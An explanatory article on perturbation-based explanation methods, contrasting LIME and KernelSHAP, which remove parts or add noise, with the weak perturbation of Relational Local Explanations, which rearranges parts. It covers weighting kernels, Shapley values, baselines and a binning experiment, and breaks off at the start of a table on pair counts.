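# Strong and Weak Perturbation in Explanation Methods Such as LIME and SHAP

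## What strong and weak perturbation mean

Perturbation-based explanation methods work out which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The two best known, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017), typically switch parts of the input off. *Relational Local Explanations* (Borisov and Kasneci, 2022) calls this sort of change a strong perturbation. It proposes a weak perturbation instead, which moves the parts around but leaves the inside of each part unchanged. The choice matters because the explanation can depend on how the input is changed.

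### From a prediction to an attribution

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Once trained, it usually gives every class a score, often a probability. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example from the original LIME paper, in which Google's Inception network processes a picture of a dog with a guitar. The network's top three classes are "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. All the other classes share the remaining 0.23.

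Explaining that one prediction means finding out what in the picture produced, say, the 0.32. It could be the neck of the guitar, the body, or something in the background that often appeared near guitars in the training photographs. An explanation usually gives each part of the input an attribution, which is a number that measures how much that part pushed the output up or down. The further the number is from zero, the more influence the part had. Each attribution is for a particular class, so the dog's face could have a positive attribution for "Labrador" and a negative one for "electric guitar".

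A network's parameters and input fully determine its output, but there are millions of parameters, and nobody can read an explanation off them directly. Perturbation methods get around this by changing the input. The review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that methods that use gradients need access to the parameters, while perturbation methods only need to run the model forward one or more times. Perturbation methods therefore work on models whose owners keep the parameters private, and on models that aren't neural networks. The drawback is computing time. Borisov and Kasneci used 5,000 altered copies to explain each image and 2,000 to explain each piece of text.

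The simplest method of this type is occlusion, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces to work by Zeiler and Fergus on image networks. It covers one region of the image, records the new score, and takes the difference:

$$\phi_p(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\text{covered at } p})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class of interest on the original image $x$, and $\phi_p(x)$ is the attribution of region $p$. If covering the guitar's neck lowers the "electric guitar" score from 0.32 to 0.12, the neck gets an attribution of 0.20. The dog's face would get a negative attribution if covering it raised the score.

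The textbook argues that no attribution method whose reasoning is much simpler than the network's can be perfectly faithful to the true causes of a prediction. Occlusion shows only that a particular change to the input produced a particular change in the score.

### Patches, superpixels and tokens

Changing a single pixel rarely affects an image classifier's output, so explanation methods change groups of pixels. A patch is one square in a regular grid laid over the image. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, divided images of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Borisov and Kasneci found that their method could handle up to about 36 to 49 patches on images of that size, depending on the picture, because each patch needs enough detail to be informative. With 49 patches, each is 32 pixels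 wide.

LIME divides images into superpixels, which are irregular segments of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Their edges tend to follow the outlines of objects, so one superpixel might cover most of a guitar's body, whereas a grid would cut it into squares.

For text, the corresponding unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. The term also covers items in other sequences. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) applies it to hospital records, where a token can be a laboratory test or a medication.

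The size of the parts determines which structure lies inside a part and which lies in the arrangement of the parts. Shuffling patches large enough to hold a whole eye leaves the eye intact, but shuffling patches only a few pixels wide destroys it. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained classifiers to tell which of several large collections an image came from, then repeated the exercise on scrambled images. Shuffling patches of size 16 barely reduced accuracy, while shuffling individual pixels reduced it drastically, even though both operations keep every pixel's colour.

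### The two definitions

Strong perturbation means changing an input by adding noise to its parts or by removing them. Removing a part of an image always means replacing it with something else, such as grey, black or a blur, because a classifier expects a full grid of pixels. Weak perturbation means rearranging the parts of an input while leaving the inside of each part intact.

One photograph that Borisov and Kasneci explain belongs to the class "basketball". Suppose it is divided into a grid of 49 patches. One strong perturbation is to paint the patches that contain the ball grey, or cover them in random speckle, which removes or damages the ball's texture. Swapping those patches with others from the corners of the picture is a weak perturbation, because it keeps the texture and seams and only moves pieces of the ball to the wrong places.

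The same can be done to one of their example sentences, "The new design is awful", which they fed to a classifier that labels text as positive or negative.

| Change | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | The new design is awful | |
| Remove a word | The new design is | Strong |
| Reorder the words | Design awful the is new | Weak |
| Replace one word with another from the same sentence | The new awful is awful | Weak, as Borisov and Kasneci carry it out |

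The last row shows weak perturbation, which Borisov and Kasneci define as "random permutation with a replacement". Their procedure replaces a randomly chosen part of the input with another part of the same input, so some parts can appear twice and others can vanish, as "design" does here. The missing word is as absent as if it had been deleted, but a real word from the sentence fills the gap. An attribution computed this way may therefore partly reflect what went missing as well as what moved.

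Their description of strong perturbation is also a little loose. They say that LIME and Integrated Gradients add random noise, and that SHAP removes information. But neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients adds noise in the ordinary sense. LIME for images greys out superpixels, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients as it takes the image in steps from a blank baseline to its original state. All three methods alter the content of the parts, which is a more useful way to understand the category.

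Borisov and Kasneci give two reasons for preferring weak perturbation. One is that local detail (the information inside a small part of the input) matters more to deep networks than global structure (how the parts are arranged). If so, shuffling the parts preserves most of what the model uses. They first argue this, plausibly, for fine-grained image recognition, such as telling similar species apart, where the classes share an overall shape and differ in the details. They later extend the claim to deep networks in general, for both images and text, with less support. Much of the work they cite concerns networks trained on shuffled material, including networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles and the language model XLNet. This work shows that a network can learn to cope with shuffling, but not that an ordinary classifier trained on intact photographs and sentences can do so.

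Their other reason is that strong perturbation produces off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on, so the model's output may be unreliable. They add that this makes the explanation vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This is a practical concern in medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that blanking out a patch of a tissue slide creates an artefact that looks like no tissue at all and distorts the attribution. However, a photograph cut up and reassembled at random is also unlike anything in a normal training set. The argument favours weak perturbation only if shuffling keeps inputs closer to the training data than removal does, and that could easily vary with the model and the size of the patches.

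### Have the terms caught on?

Later work has mostly not adopted the terms "strong" and "weak" perturbation. An arXiv search for papers citing *Relational Local Explanations* (2022) turned up only the paper itself. That is thin evidence on its own, but later papers on the same operations also use other names. OrdShap, by Hill and colleagues, is probably the closest relative of the 2022 method. It reorders the tokens within a single input and gives separate attributions to a token's content and its position. Hill and colleagues describe this as permuting feature order, and they don't cite Borisov and Kasneci. *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* (2024) tests image classifiers with both kinds of change on the same set of images, under the names "patch shuffling" and "patch blackening". In pathology, *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) uses "coordinate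 shuffling" for an experiment that keeps the patches' content fixed and scrambles only their recorded positions. Anyone looking for evidence about weak perturbation will have to search for these other names.

"Weak perturbation" also has a different meaning, so searching for the term can mislead. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) study changes to a question or to a language model's written reasoning. They rate each change from 0 to 3 by how much it interferes with the reasoning and shifts support to another answer. In their sense, a strong perturbation should change the answer and a weak one should not.

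The two meanings can easily classify the same change in opposite ways. Suppose a model reads "The dog chased the cat" and must answer which animal ran away. Deleting the first "the" is a strong perturbation for Borisov and Kasneci because it removes a part, but it would be weak for Le and colleagues because the answer stays the same. Swapping "dog" and "cat" is a weak perturbation for Borisov and Kasneci, but it would be strong for Le and colleagues because it reverses the answer.

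"Weak" in the 2022 sense describes the type of change, and a weak perturbation can still have a large effect on a prediction. Hill and colleagues give an example from a model that uses a patient's records to predict whether a hospital stay will last at least three days. The model originally predicted a shorter stay for one patient, but putting the same tests and medications in a different order often flipped the prediction.

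### Neighbouring ideas

The word "local" can be confusing because it has two meanings here. A local explanation is about one prediction, while a global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs. Local detail is what lies inside one small part of the input, such as a region of an image or a stretch of text. LIME and SHAP produce local explanations regardless of how they change local detail. Local fidelity is how closely a simple stand-in model matches the complex one around a single input, so "local" in this term does not refer to the size of the patches.

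*Trustworthy Machine Learning* also distinguishes local perturbations, which change the input very slightly, from global perturbations, which switch features off entirely. Gradients, which are local in this sense, are mathematically well understood and don't require choosing a replacement for a missing part, but they only show the effect of an infinitesimal change. Switching a feature off answers a more natural question but requires choosing a replacement. The textbook calls this distinction "an independent axis of variation" from whether the explanation is local. One of its examples is a 2017 method by Zintgraf and colleagues that replaces an image patch with plausible content and measures the effect. The explanation is local because it covers one image, while the perturbation is global because the replacement can differ greatly from the original, and "spatially local" because it alters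 only a small patch.

A perturbation is strong if it alters the inside of the parts and weak if it doesn't, regardless of the size of the change. Adding a trace of random noise to every pixel is therefore strong, even though the change is tiny. Swapping two patches of 32 by 32 pixels is weak because it only moves them, even though it can give 2,048 pixels completely different values.

Permutation feature importance, an older technique that goes back to Leo Breiman's work in 2001, also relies on shuffling. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes it as shuffling one feature's values across the entire dataset and measuring how much worse the classifier performs. In a table of loan applicants, for example, it would give each applicant another applicant's income. Cedro and Chlebus applied the idea to images, including chest X-rays,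 by swapping the patch at a given grid position between the images in a batch and leaving the rest of each image unchanged. A square of one patient's lung ends up at the same position in another patient's X-ray. This is closer to removal than to weak perturbation because it replaces the patch's content, whereas a weak perturbation would move the square to a new place in the same X-ray.

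## How LIME and SHAP remove parts or add noise

LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, follow almost the same procedure. Both split the input into parts, switch off random subsets of them, run the model on each altered copy, and fit a linear surrogate to the outputs. The surrogate is a weighted sum that approximates the model near one input, and its coefficients are the attributions. The two methods differ mainly in how much weight each altered copy gets in the fit, and this difference alone can produce different attributions for the same prediction.

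### Making the altered copies

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) represents each copy as a list with a 1 for each part that is present and a 0 for each part that is absent. If LIME divided the photograph of the dog and guitar into five superpixels, the list (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) would represent a copy without the third and fifth.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set out what the software does with a picture. By default it finds the superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. It then tosses a fair coin for each superpixel. Heads leaves the superpixel alone, and tails fills it with its own mean colour. For a pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$, the new value is

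$$x_u = z_j\,\xi_u + (1 - z_j)\,\bar{\xi}_u$$

where $\xi_u$ is the original value, $z_j$ is the coin toss (1 or 0) and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the baseline value, meaning whatever goes in place of the removed part. The user can choose a fixed colour such as black instead of the mean.

Because the image software tosses a fair coin for each superpixel, its neighbourhood (the set of copies, with their weights) consists almost entirely of pictures with about half their superpixels blanked out. Garreau and Mardaoui's pictures have around 100 superpixels. With 100 tosses, about 96% of the copies lose between 40 and 60 superpixels, and a copy that loses fewer than ten practically never occurs. The procedure in the original paper produced plenty of lightly altered copies, because it first picked how many parts to draw, with every number equally likely, and then picked which ones.

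According to the LIME package's documentation, the default for text is to delete every occurrence of a word. Another setting treats each occurrence separately and replaces it with the made-up word UNKWORDZ, which keeps the other words in position. In the documentation, this setting is reserved for classifiers that use word order. Most modern language models use word order, so the default is often the wrong choice for them.

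Running the model on the copies takes most of the time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to run 5,000 copies through a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. Running the copies can be much faster now. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds to run 512 copies of a short text through small language models built for quick decisions.

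However, an on/off list cannot explain some predictions, no matter how much computing is used. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every superpixel is sepia, so no pattern of present and absent superpixels can explain the label.

### How LIME weights the copies

LIME is supposed to describe the model near the original input, so copies closer to the original count for more. In the original paper the weight is an exponential kernel:

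$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

The software differs from the paper in two ways. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between images pixel by pixel, but the package's default is the cosine distance between the copy's on/off list and a list of all ones. If a copy keeps a fraction $k$ of its superpixels, that distance is $1 - \sqrt{k}$. The package also takes the square root of the kernel, a step visible in code built on top of LIME such as DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*. This puts a 2 in the denominator of the exponent. With the default width of 0.25, a picture with half its superpixels removed gets

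$$D = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293, \qquad \pi = \exp\left(-\frac{0.293^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right) \approx 0.503$$

Without the square root, the weight would be 0.253, so using the package's width in the paper's formula gives a weight about half the package's.

This weight depends only on how many superpixels are missing, so a superpixel covering a large stretch of sky counts the same as one covering a single tuning peg. The weights also do little to favour copies close to the original, because the coin tosses produce hardly any. A copy with 40 of 100 superpixels removed has a weight of 0.67, and one with 60 removed has a weight of 0.34.

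LIME then chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \left( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij} \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the weighted squared error between the model's outputs and the surrogate's. The second, a ridge penalty, discourages large coefficients. The package sets $\lambda$ to 1, which Garreau and Mardaoui found small enough to ignore with 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues instead kept the explanation short by first selecting a fixed number of parts (ten in their image examples) and then fitting coefficients to those alone.

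### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the parts of the input and the winnings are the model's score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of part $i$, out of $M$ parts, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

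The term in square brackets is the change in score from adding part $i$ to the parts already present. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order of adding the parts.

Suppose only the neck and body of the guitar matter. The "electric guitar" score is 0.02 with neither, 0.20 with the neck alone, 0.12 with the body alone and 0.32 with both. The neck raises the score by 0.18 if it is added first and by 0.20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.19. The body raises it by 0.10 or 0.12, so its Shapley value is 0.11. The two values sum to 0.30, the full rise from 0.02 to 0.32. Occlusion, which covers one part at a time, would give 0.20 and 0.12, for a sum of 0.32 instead of 0.30.

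*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The attributions plus the score of the empty input add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A part that was already missing gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, the part's attribution doesn't fall (consistency).

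Shapley values are unique only for a fixed choice of what replaces an absent part. Filling the gaps with black gives different values of $v(S)$ than filling them with blur, so the resulting Shapley values may also differ, even though both sets satisfy all three properties.

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset. With 49 patches that means more than 560 trillion runs of the model. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted regression, as LIME does, but a subset that keeps $s$ of the $M$ parts gets the weight

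$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

where $\binom{M}{s}$ is the number of subsets of size $s$. With four parts and two kept, this is $3/(6 \times 2 \times 2) = 0.125$. The full set of weights looks quite unlike LIME's:

| Parts kept, of four | Number of subsets | KernelSHAP weight for each | LIME weight for each (image defaults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.135 |
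| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the model exactly on the full input and on the empty one. In practice, the software imposes these two matches as constraints. They guarantee that SHAP's attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs, whereas LIME's attributions need not.

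The finite weights follow from rewriting the Shapley formula as one average minus another. The first average takes the mean score of the subsets of each size that contain part $i$, then averages those means over all the sizes. The second does the same for the subsets without part $i$. Each subset of size $s$ therefore has a multiplier of $1/\bigl(s\binom{M}{s}\bigr)$ if it contains part $i$, and $-1/\bigl((M-s)\binom{M}{s}\bigr)$ if it doesn't.

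Solving the regression with the two constraints also gives a weighted sum of the scores. With KernelSHAP's weights, the multipliers are

$$\pi(s)\,\frac{M-s}{M-1} \quad \text{with part } i, \qquad -\pi(s)\,\frac{s}{M-1} \quad \text{without it}$$

Substituting the formula for $\pi(s)$ cancels $M-s$ in one case and $s$ in the other, leaving exactly the Shapley multipliers. LIME's kernel doesn't produce this cancellation. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights were chosen by judgement and that its coefficients can therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

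The two methods also learn from different altered copies of the input. With 100 parts, KernelSHAP gives about 20% of its total finite weight to subsets that keep only one part or all but one, and about 8% to subsets that keep between 40 and 60. In LIME's image software, about 96% of the copies keep between 40 and 60 parts.

### Where noise comes in

The changes described so far all remove parts of the input. LIME treats tables differently, and Borisov and Kasneci's description of it as adding noise fits tables better than images or text.

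Values in a table can't easily be left out, because a model that predicts income needs some number in the age column. LIME therefore draws new values at random. According to its documentation, it samples categories by how common they are and numerical values from a normal distribution with the training data's spread. By default, this distribution is centred on the training data's mean rather than on the person whose prediction is being explained. For a 70-year-old in a dataset with an average age of 38, most of the altered copies would be far younger.

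By default, the package then divides each numerical column into quartiles. It gives the surrogate only a 1 if the copy's value falls in the same quartile as the original, or a 0 if it doesn't, which makes the result look like removal again.

For tabular data, KernelSHAP replaces an absent feature's value with values from a background dataset, usually rows of the training data, and averages the model's outputs. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, the replacement values should be plausible given the features still present, but the usual shortcut is to treat the features as independent.

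Genuine noise appears in C-LIME, a variant for continuous features. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, make each copy by adding Gaussian noise to the input itself. Since the copies already cluster around the original, C-LIME weights them equally, and it drops the penalty on large coefficients. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, the coefficient of feature $i$ settles, with enough copies, at

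$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\bigl(f(a),\, a_i\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy. This is the slope of the model's output against that feature. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies, converges on the same answer.

Adding noise therefore measures something different from removing a feature. C-LIME estimates how steeply the score changes as a feature's value slightly increases or decreases, while removal estimates how much the score changes when the baseline replaces the feature's actual value. A feature can matter a great deal by one measure and not at all by the other, for instance when the score is flat around the input's current value but different at the baseline.

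The user chooses the amount of noise, $\sigma$. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on how fast the explanation can change between neighbouring inputs is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so explanations can be less stable with less noise. In their experiments, however, less noise made the explanations look stable with fewer copies. The two results are compatible because the bound is for the worst case with unlimited copies.

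### Choosing the parts and the baseline

Using smaller parts locates a cause more precisely but can make it look weaker. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. They found that LIME's coefficient for each superpixel depends on how many superpixels the shape crosses. With a very wide kernel, their formula gives 1 if the shape lies within one superpixel, 0.5 each if it crosses two, and 0.125 each if it crosses four. The Shapley values for the same model would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25 per superpixel, which total 1 in each case. A user who cuts the image more finely could wrongly conclude from LIME's smaller coefficients that the shape no longer mattered.

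The size of the parts seems to matter less for text, at least between words and pieces of words. Delaunay tried both with a small language model, removed the parts that each explanation ranked highest, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The drops for the two sizes were within 0.03 of each other.

The baseline value can hide a feature the model depends on. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its mean colour, which hardly changes one that was already nearly uniform, so a plain white wall gets an attribution near zero even if the model depends on it. The same happens in Garreau and Mardaoui's example when a superpixel's mean is bright enough to keep the shape detector on. A black baseline would switch the detector off, but it would hardly change an object that is already black.

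For text, Delaunay compared deleting words with replacing them with a mask placeholder. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the words KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.658 with deletion and 0.584 with the placeholder. Removing random words lowered it by 0.195 with deletion and 0.297 with the placeholder, so KernelSHAP's lead over a random ranking was 0.46 with deletion but only 0.29 with the placeholder. The most likely reason is that the placeholder itself disturbs the model, so the missing word doesn't cause all of the measured drop.

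The background data play the same role in a table. *RelShap* (2026) used a dataset with columns for age and life stage, which KernelSHAP filled in independently. In 31.8% of the subsets the two columns contradicted each other, as with a 35-year-old whose life stage was "older", and life stage received attribution it shouldn't have. How the user condenses the background data can also matter. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used 40 real rows instead of averaged ones, because averaging the number codes for occupations would have produced codes that don't correspond to any occupation.

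### Choosing the number of copies and the kernel width

More copies make an explanation more repeatable. The LIME package draws 1,000 by default for images and 5,000 for text and tables. Xplique, a library for explaining neural networks, draws only 150 by default, and Interpreto, a library for language models, draws 100. A surrogate for 100 parts has 101 coefficients, so these lower defaults provide few or no copies beyond the minimum needed to estimate them.

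Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients stabilize once the number of copies exceeds a bound proportional to $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Nobody needs that many copies in practice, so the bound can't be used to choose a number, but it suggests that finer segments and narrower kernels require more copies.

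Patel used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain predictions for 120 people in a census dataset, running each method several times per person and changing only the random seed. On a common scale, the attribution for age varied about five times as much between runs with LIME as with KernelSHAP. The median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The comparison favors KernelSHAP because it used up to 60,000 model evaluations (1,500 subsets with 40 background rows each), while LIME used 5,000.

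Only LIME requires a choice of kernel width, since KernelSHAP's formula has no width. A very wide kernel weights all the copies equally. For images, each coefficient then becomes the average score with the superpixel present minus the average score with it absent. A very narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to the original and a few of the least altered copies, which are too few to separate the effects of 100 superpixels. The documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, similarly warns that most examples can get weights so low that the area close to the original is too small to be interesting.

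LIME's default kernel width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is three quarters of the greatest possible distance between two on/off lists. This is so wide that, with the same kernel as for images, a row in which every feature has changed still gets a weight of 0.41.

A width is also meaningful only relative to the distances it is used with. LIME's text explainer has a default width of 25, a hundred times its image default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around LIME's image explainer, also has a default of 25. If the wrapper passes 25 on unchanged and distances never exceed 1, every copy gets a weight above 0.999 and the explanation isn't local in any useful sense. Printing the weights before trusting the result would reveal this problem.

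Users can also choose whether to explain probabilities or log-odds, which don't flatten near 0 and 1 as probabilities do. In Delaunay's example, a hospital note contains two alarming signs, either of which is enough for an urgent label. Removing one cuts the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the sign looks unimportant on the probability scale. In tests where any one of several planted words was enough to trigger an answer, KernelSHAP recovered the interaction between the words in 89% to 100% of cases with log-odds and 57% to 82% with probabilities.

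### What happens when someone bins a column

Patel's main experiment, from November 2026, tested the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands, one of the most common choices made before an explainer runs. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2. Patel used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain the predictions for the same 120 people under each scheme.

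The table shows the typical change in the attribution for age, divided by the change from rerunning the same explainer with a new seed.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

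KernelSHAP's attributions changed by more than its own noise every time, while LIME's clearly exceeded its noise only with three bands. KernelSHAP's lower noise explains part of this difference, but its attributions also changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's on a common scale.

At most 5.8% of the people switched class, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the bands, kept the same prediction even though KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed a lot. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three were typically the same. Someone who only wants to know which features mattered most would notice nothing, but an applicant who asked how much age counted would get a different answer.

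This is not evidence in LIME's favour. Patel shows that, for KernelSHAP, binning the age column is mathematically identical to explaining a person whose age is the midpoint, against background rows with binned ages. The model received a different input, so a change in attribution may have reflected a real change. KernelSHAP's values must also add up to the output, so any shift in the output must appear in the features' values, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME's noise could also be hiding an effect of similar size.

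The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the multiples won't carry over to other settings, but the method is easy to reuse. Before attributing a difference between two explanations to the model or the data, a user can rerun the explainer with a new seed and see how much the numbers change when only the seed differs.

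## How to explain a prediction by rearranging its parts

Relational Local Explanations (RLE), the method that introduced weak perturbation, works much like LIME, but it makes the altered copies by rearranging parts instead of blanking them out, and the surrogate's inputs record which parts are next to each other instead of which are present. This gives a score for every pair of parts, and Borisov and Kasneci average these scores into one attribution per part.

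### The algorithm

1. Cut the input into parts. An image becomes an N by N grid of patches, and a text becomes a list of words or groups of words.
2. Make an altered copy by filling places in the input with other parts of the same input. This happens "with replacement", so a part can appear twice or not at all.
3. Record which parts are now neighbours. In an image, a patch's neighbours are the ones above, below, left and right of it. In a sentence, they are the words before and after.
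4. Run the model on the copy and keep its score for the class of interest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, then fit a surrogate that predicts the score from the neighbours.
6. Average the surrogate's coefficients for each part.

The record in step 3 is an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each part. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if parts $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. If $i$ is next to $j$ then $j$ is next to $i$, so the upper triangle of the matrix mirrors the lower one, and RLE uses only the lower triangle.

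For the sentence "The new design is awful", the lower triangle has ten entries, one for each pair of words. This is what the surrogate receives for the original and for two altered copies:

| Pair | The new design is awful | Design awful the is new | The new awful is awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, new | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the, design | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the, is | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the, awful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| new, design | 1 | 0 | 0 |
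| new, is | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| new, awful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| design, is | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| design, awful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| is, awful | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last copy, "design" is missing, so all of its pairs are 0. The matrix has one row for each part of the original, so the two occurrences of "awful" share a row.

The surrogate is a weighted sum of these entries:

$$g(A) = \sum_{i > j} w_{ij} A_{ij}$$

RLE chooses the coefficients $w_{ij}$ that minimise

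$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl( f(x_k) - g(A_k) \bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th altered copy, $A_k$ is its adjacency matrix and $f(x_k)$ is the model's score. The penalty $\Omega$ discourages complicated surrogates. Borisov and Kasneci call the regression sparse, which means that the penalty should set many coefficients to exactly zero. A coefficient of −0.1 for "is, awful" would mean that the score tends to be 0.1 lower when those two words are next to each other, wherever in the sentence they are.

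Unlike LIME's formula, this one has no kernel, so a copy that barely differs from the original gets the same weight as a completely scrambled one.

### What "with replacement" could mean

In mathematics, a permutation uses every item exactly once, so "random permutation with a replacement" is close to a contradiction. In their formal description of the step, Borisov and Kasneci replace a single randomly chosen part with another part of the same input. Elsewhere they write of shuffling the global structure and changing the order of the words, which suggests that most of the parts move. It is unclear from their text which version the method uses. Anyone who plans to use RLE should first check this step in their published code (unnir/rle), because the two versions produce very different altered copies.

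The table shows what each reading would do to a picture with 36 patches, with an ordinary shuffle for comparison.

| Operation | Patches lost from each copy | Patches still in their original place | Possible copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one patch | 1 | 35 | 1,260 |
| Redraw every position at random | 13 on average | 1 on average | about $10^{56}$ |
| Shuffle, using each patch once | 0 | 1 on average | about $4 \times 10^{41}$ |

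The figure of 13 comes from a short calculation. If each of $m$ positions gets a random part, a given part misses any one position with probability $1 - 1/m$, so it misses all of them with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m$$

The probability that a given patch is missing from a copy is 0.363 for 36 patches and 0.364 for 49. About 36% of the patches are missing from each copy, another 37% or so appear once, and the remaining 26% appear at least twice. In a seven-word sentence, each word is missing from 34% of the copies.

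Replacing a single patch removes less content, but every copy then amounts to an occlusion, with another patch from the same picture as the baseline value. On either reading, RLE removes content as well as rearranging it.

The number of altered copies is a clue to which reading is right. Borisov and Kasneci used 2,000 for each text. One of their sentences has seven words, so there are only 42 ways to replace one word with another from the sentence. If RLE made only one such replacement per copy, the model would process each version about 48 times and return the same score every time. Borisov and Kasneci also observed that more copies gave better explanations, which would make little sense for short sentences if most copies were repeats. This suggests that RLE redraws many positions at once. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they deliberately used similar settings for all the methods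 they compared and may not have tuned the number of copies for RLE.

### Why the lost parts matter

If a classifier's score depends only on which patches are present, not on their arrangement, an ordinary shuffle would never change the score. The surrogate would then have no variation to fit, and its attributions would not show which patches matter. Such a classifier is the extreme case of the premise behind weak perturbation, that local detail matters more than global structure.

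Redrawing the positions at random would give a useful explanation of the same classifier. In the basketball photograph, the score would fall whenever the patches showing the ball were missing. The surrogate could detect this because a missing patch has no neighbours, so all of its pairs are 0. The ball's patches would rightly get high attributions, but all of the evidence for those attributions would come from removing and duplicating patches, not from rearranging them.

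Something similar probably happens with text. Borisov and Kasneci's text examples used DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify sentiment. When Hill and colleagues permuted the input features of film reviews, the output of a DistilBERT sentiment classifier stayed relatively flat, and they concluded that sentence order affected its predictions only mildly. If the classifier in the RLE experiments behaves the same way, its explanations depend more on missing and repeated words than on the new word order.

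RLE still differs from LIME and SHAP in that it fills the gap with a real patch from the same photograph, so there is no grey square and the user doesn't have to choose a baseline colour. However, the replacement can itself carry evidence. If a patch of the ball replaces a patch of the floor, the score could change because the copy has less floor or because it has more ball.

### How many pairs there are to estimate

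Borisov and Kasneci say they limit the number of patches to 36 to 49 because each patch needs to contain enough detail. Keeping the number low also leaves the surrogate fewer coefficients to estimate. An input with $m$ parts has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and the surrogate has to estimate a coefficient for each pair from the 5,000 altered copies of an image.

| Grid | Patches | Pairs to estimate | Copies per pair, with 5,000 copies | Pairs that touch in an ordinary shuffle |
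|---|---|---|---|---|
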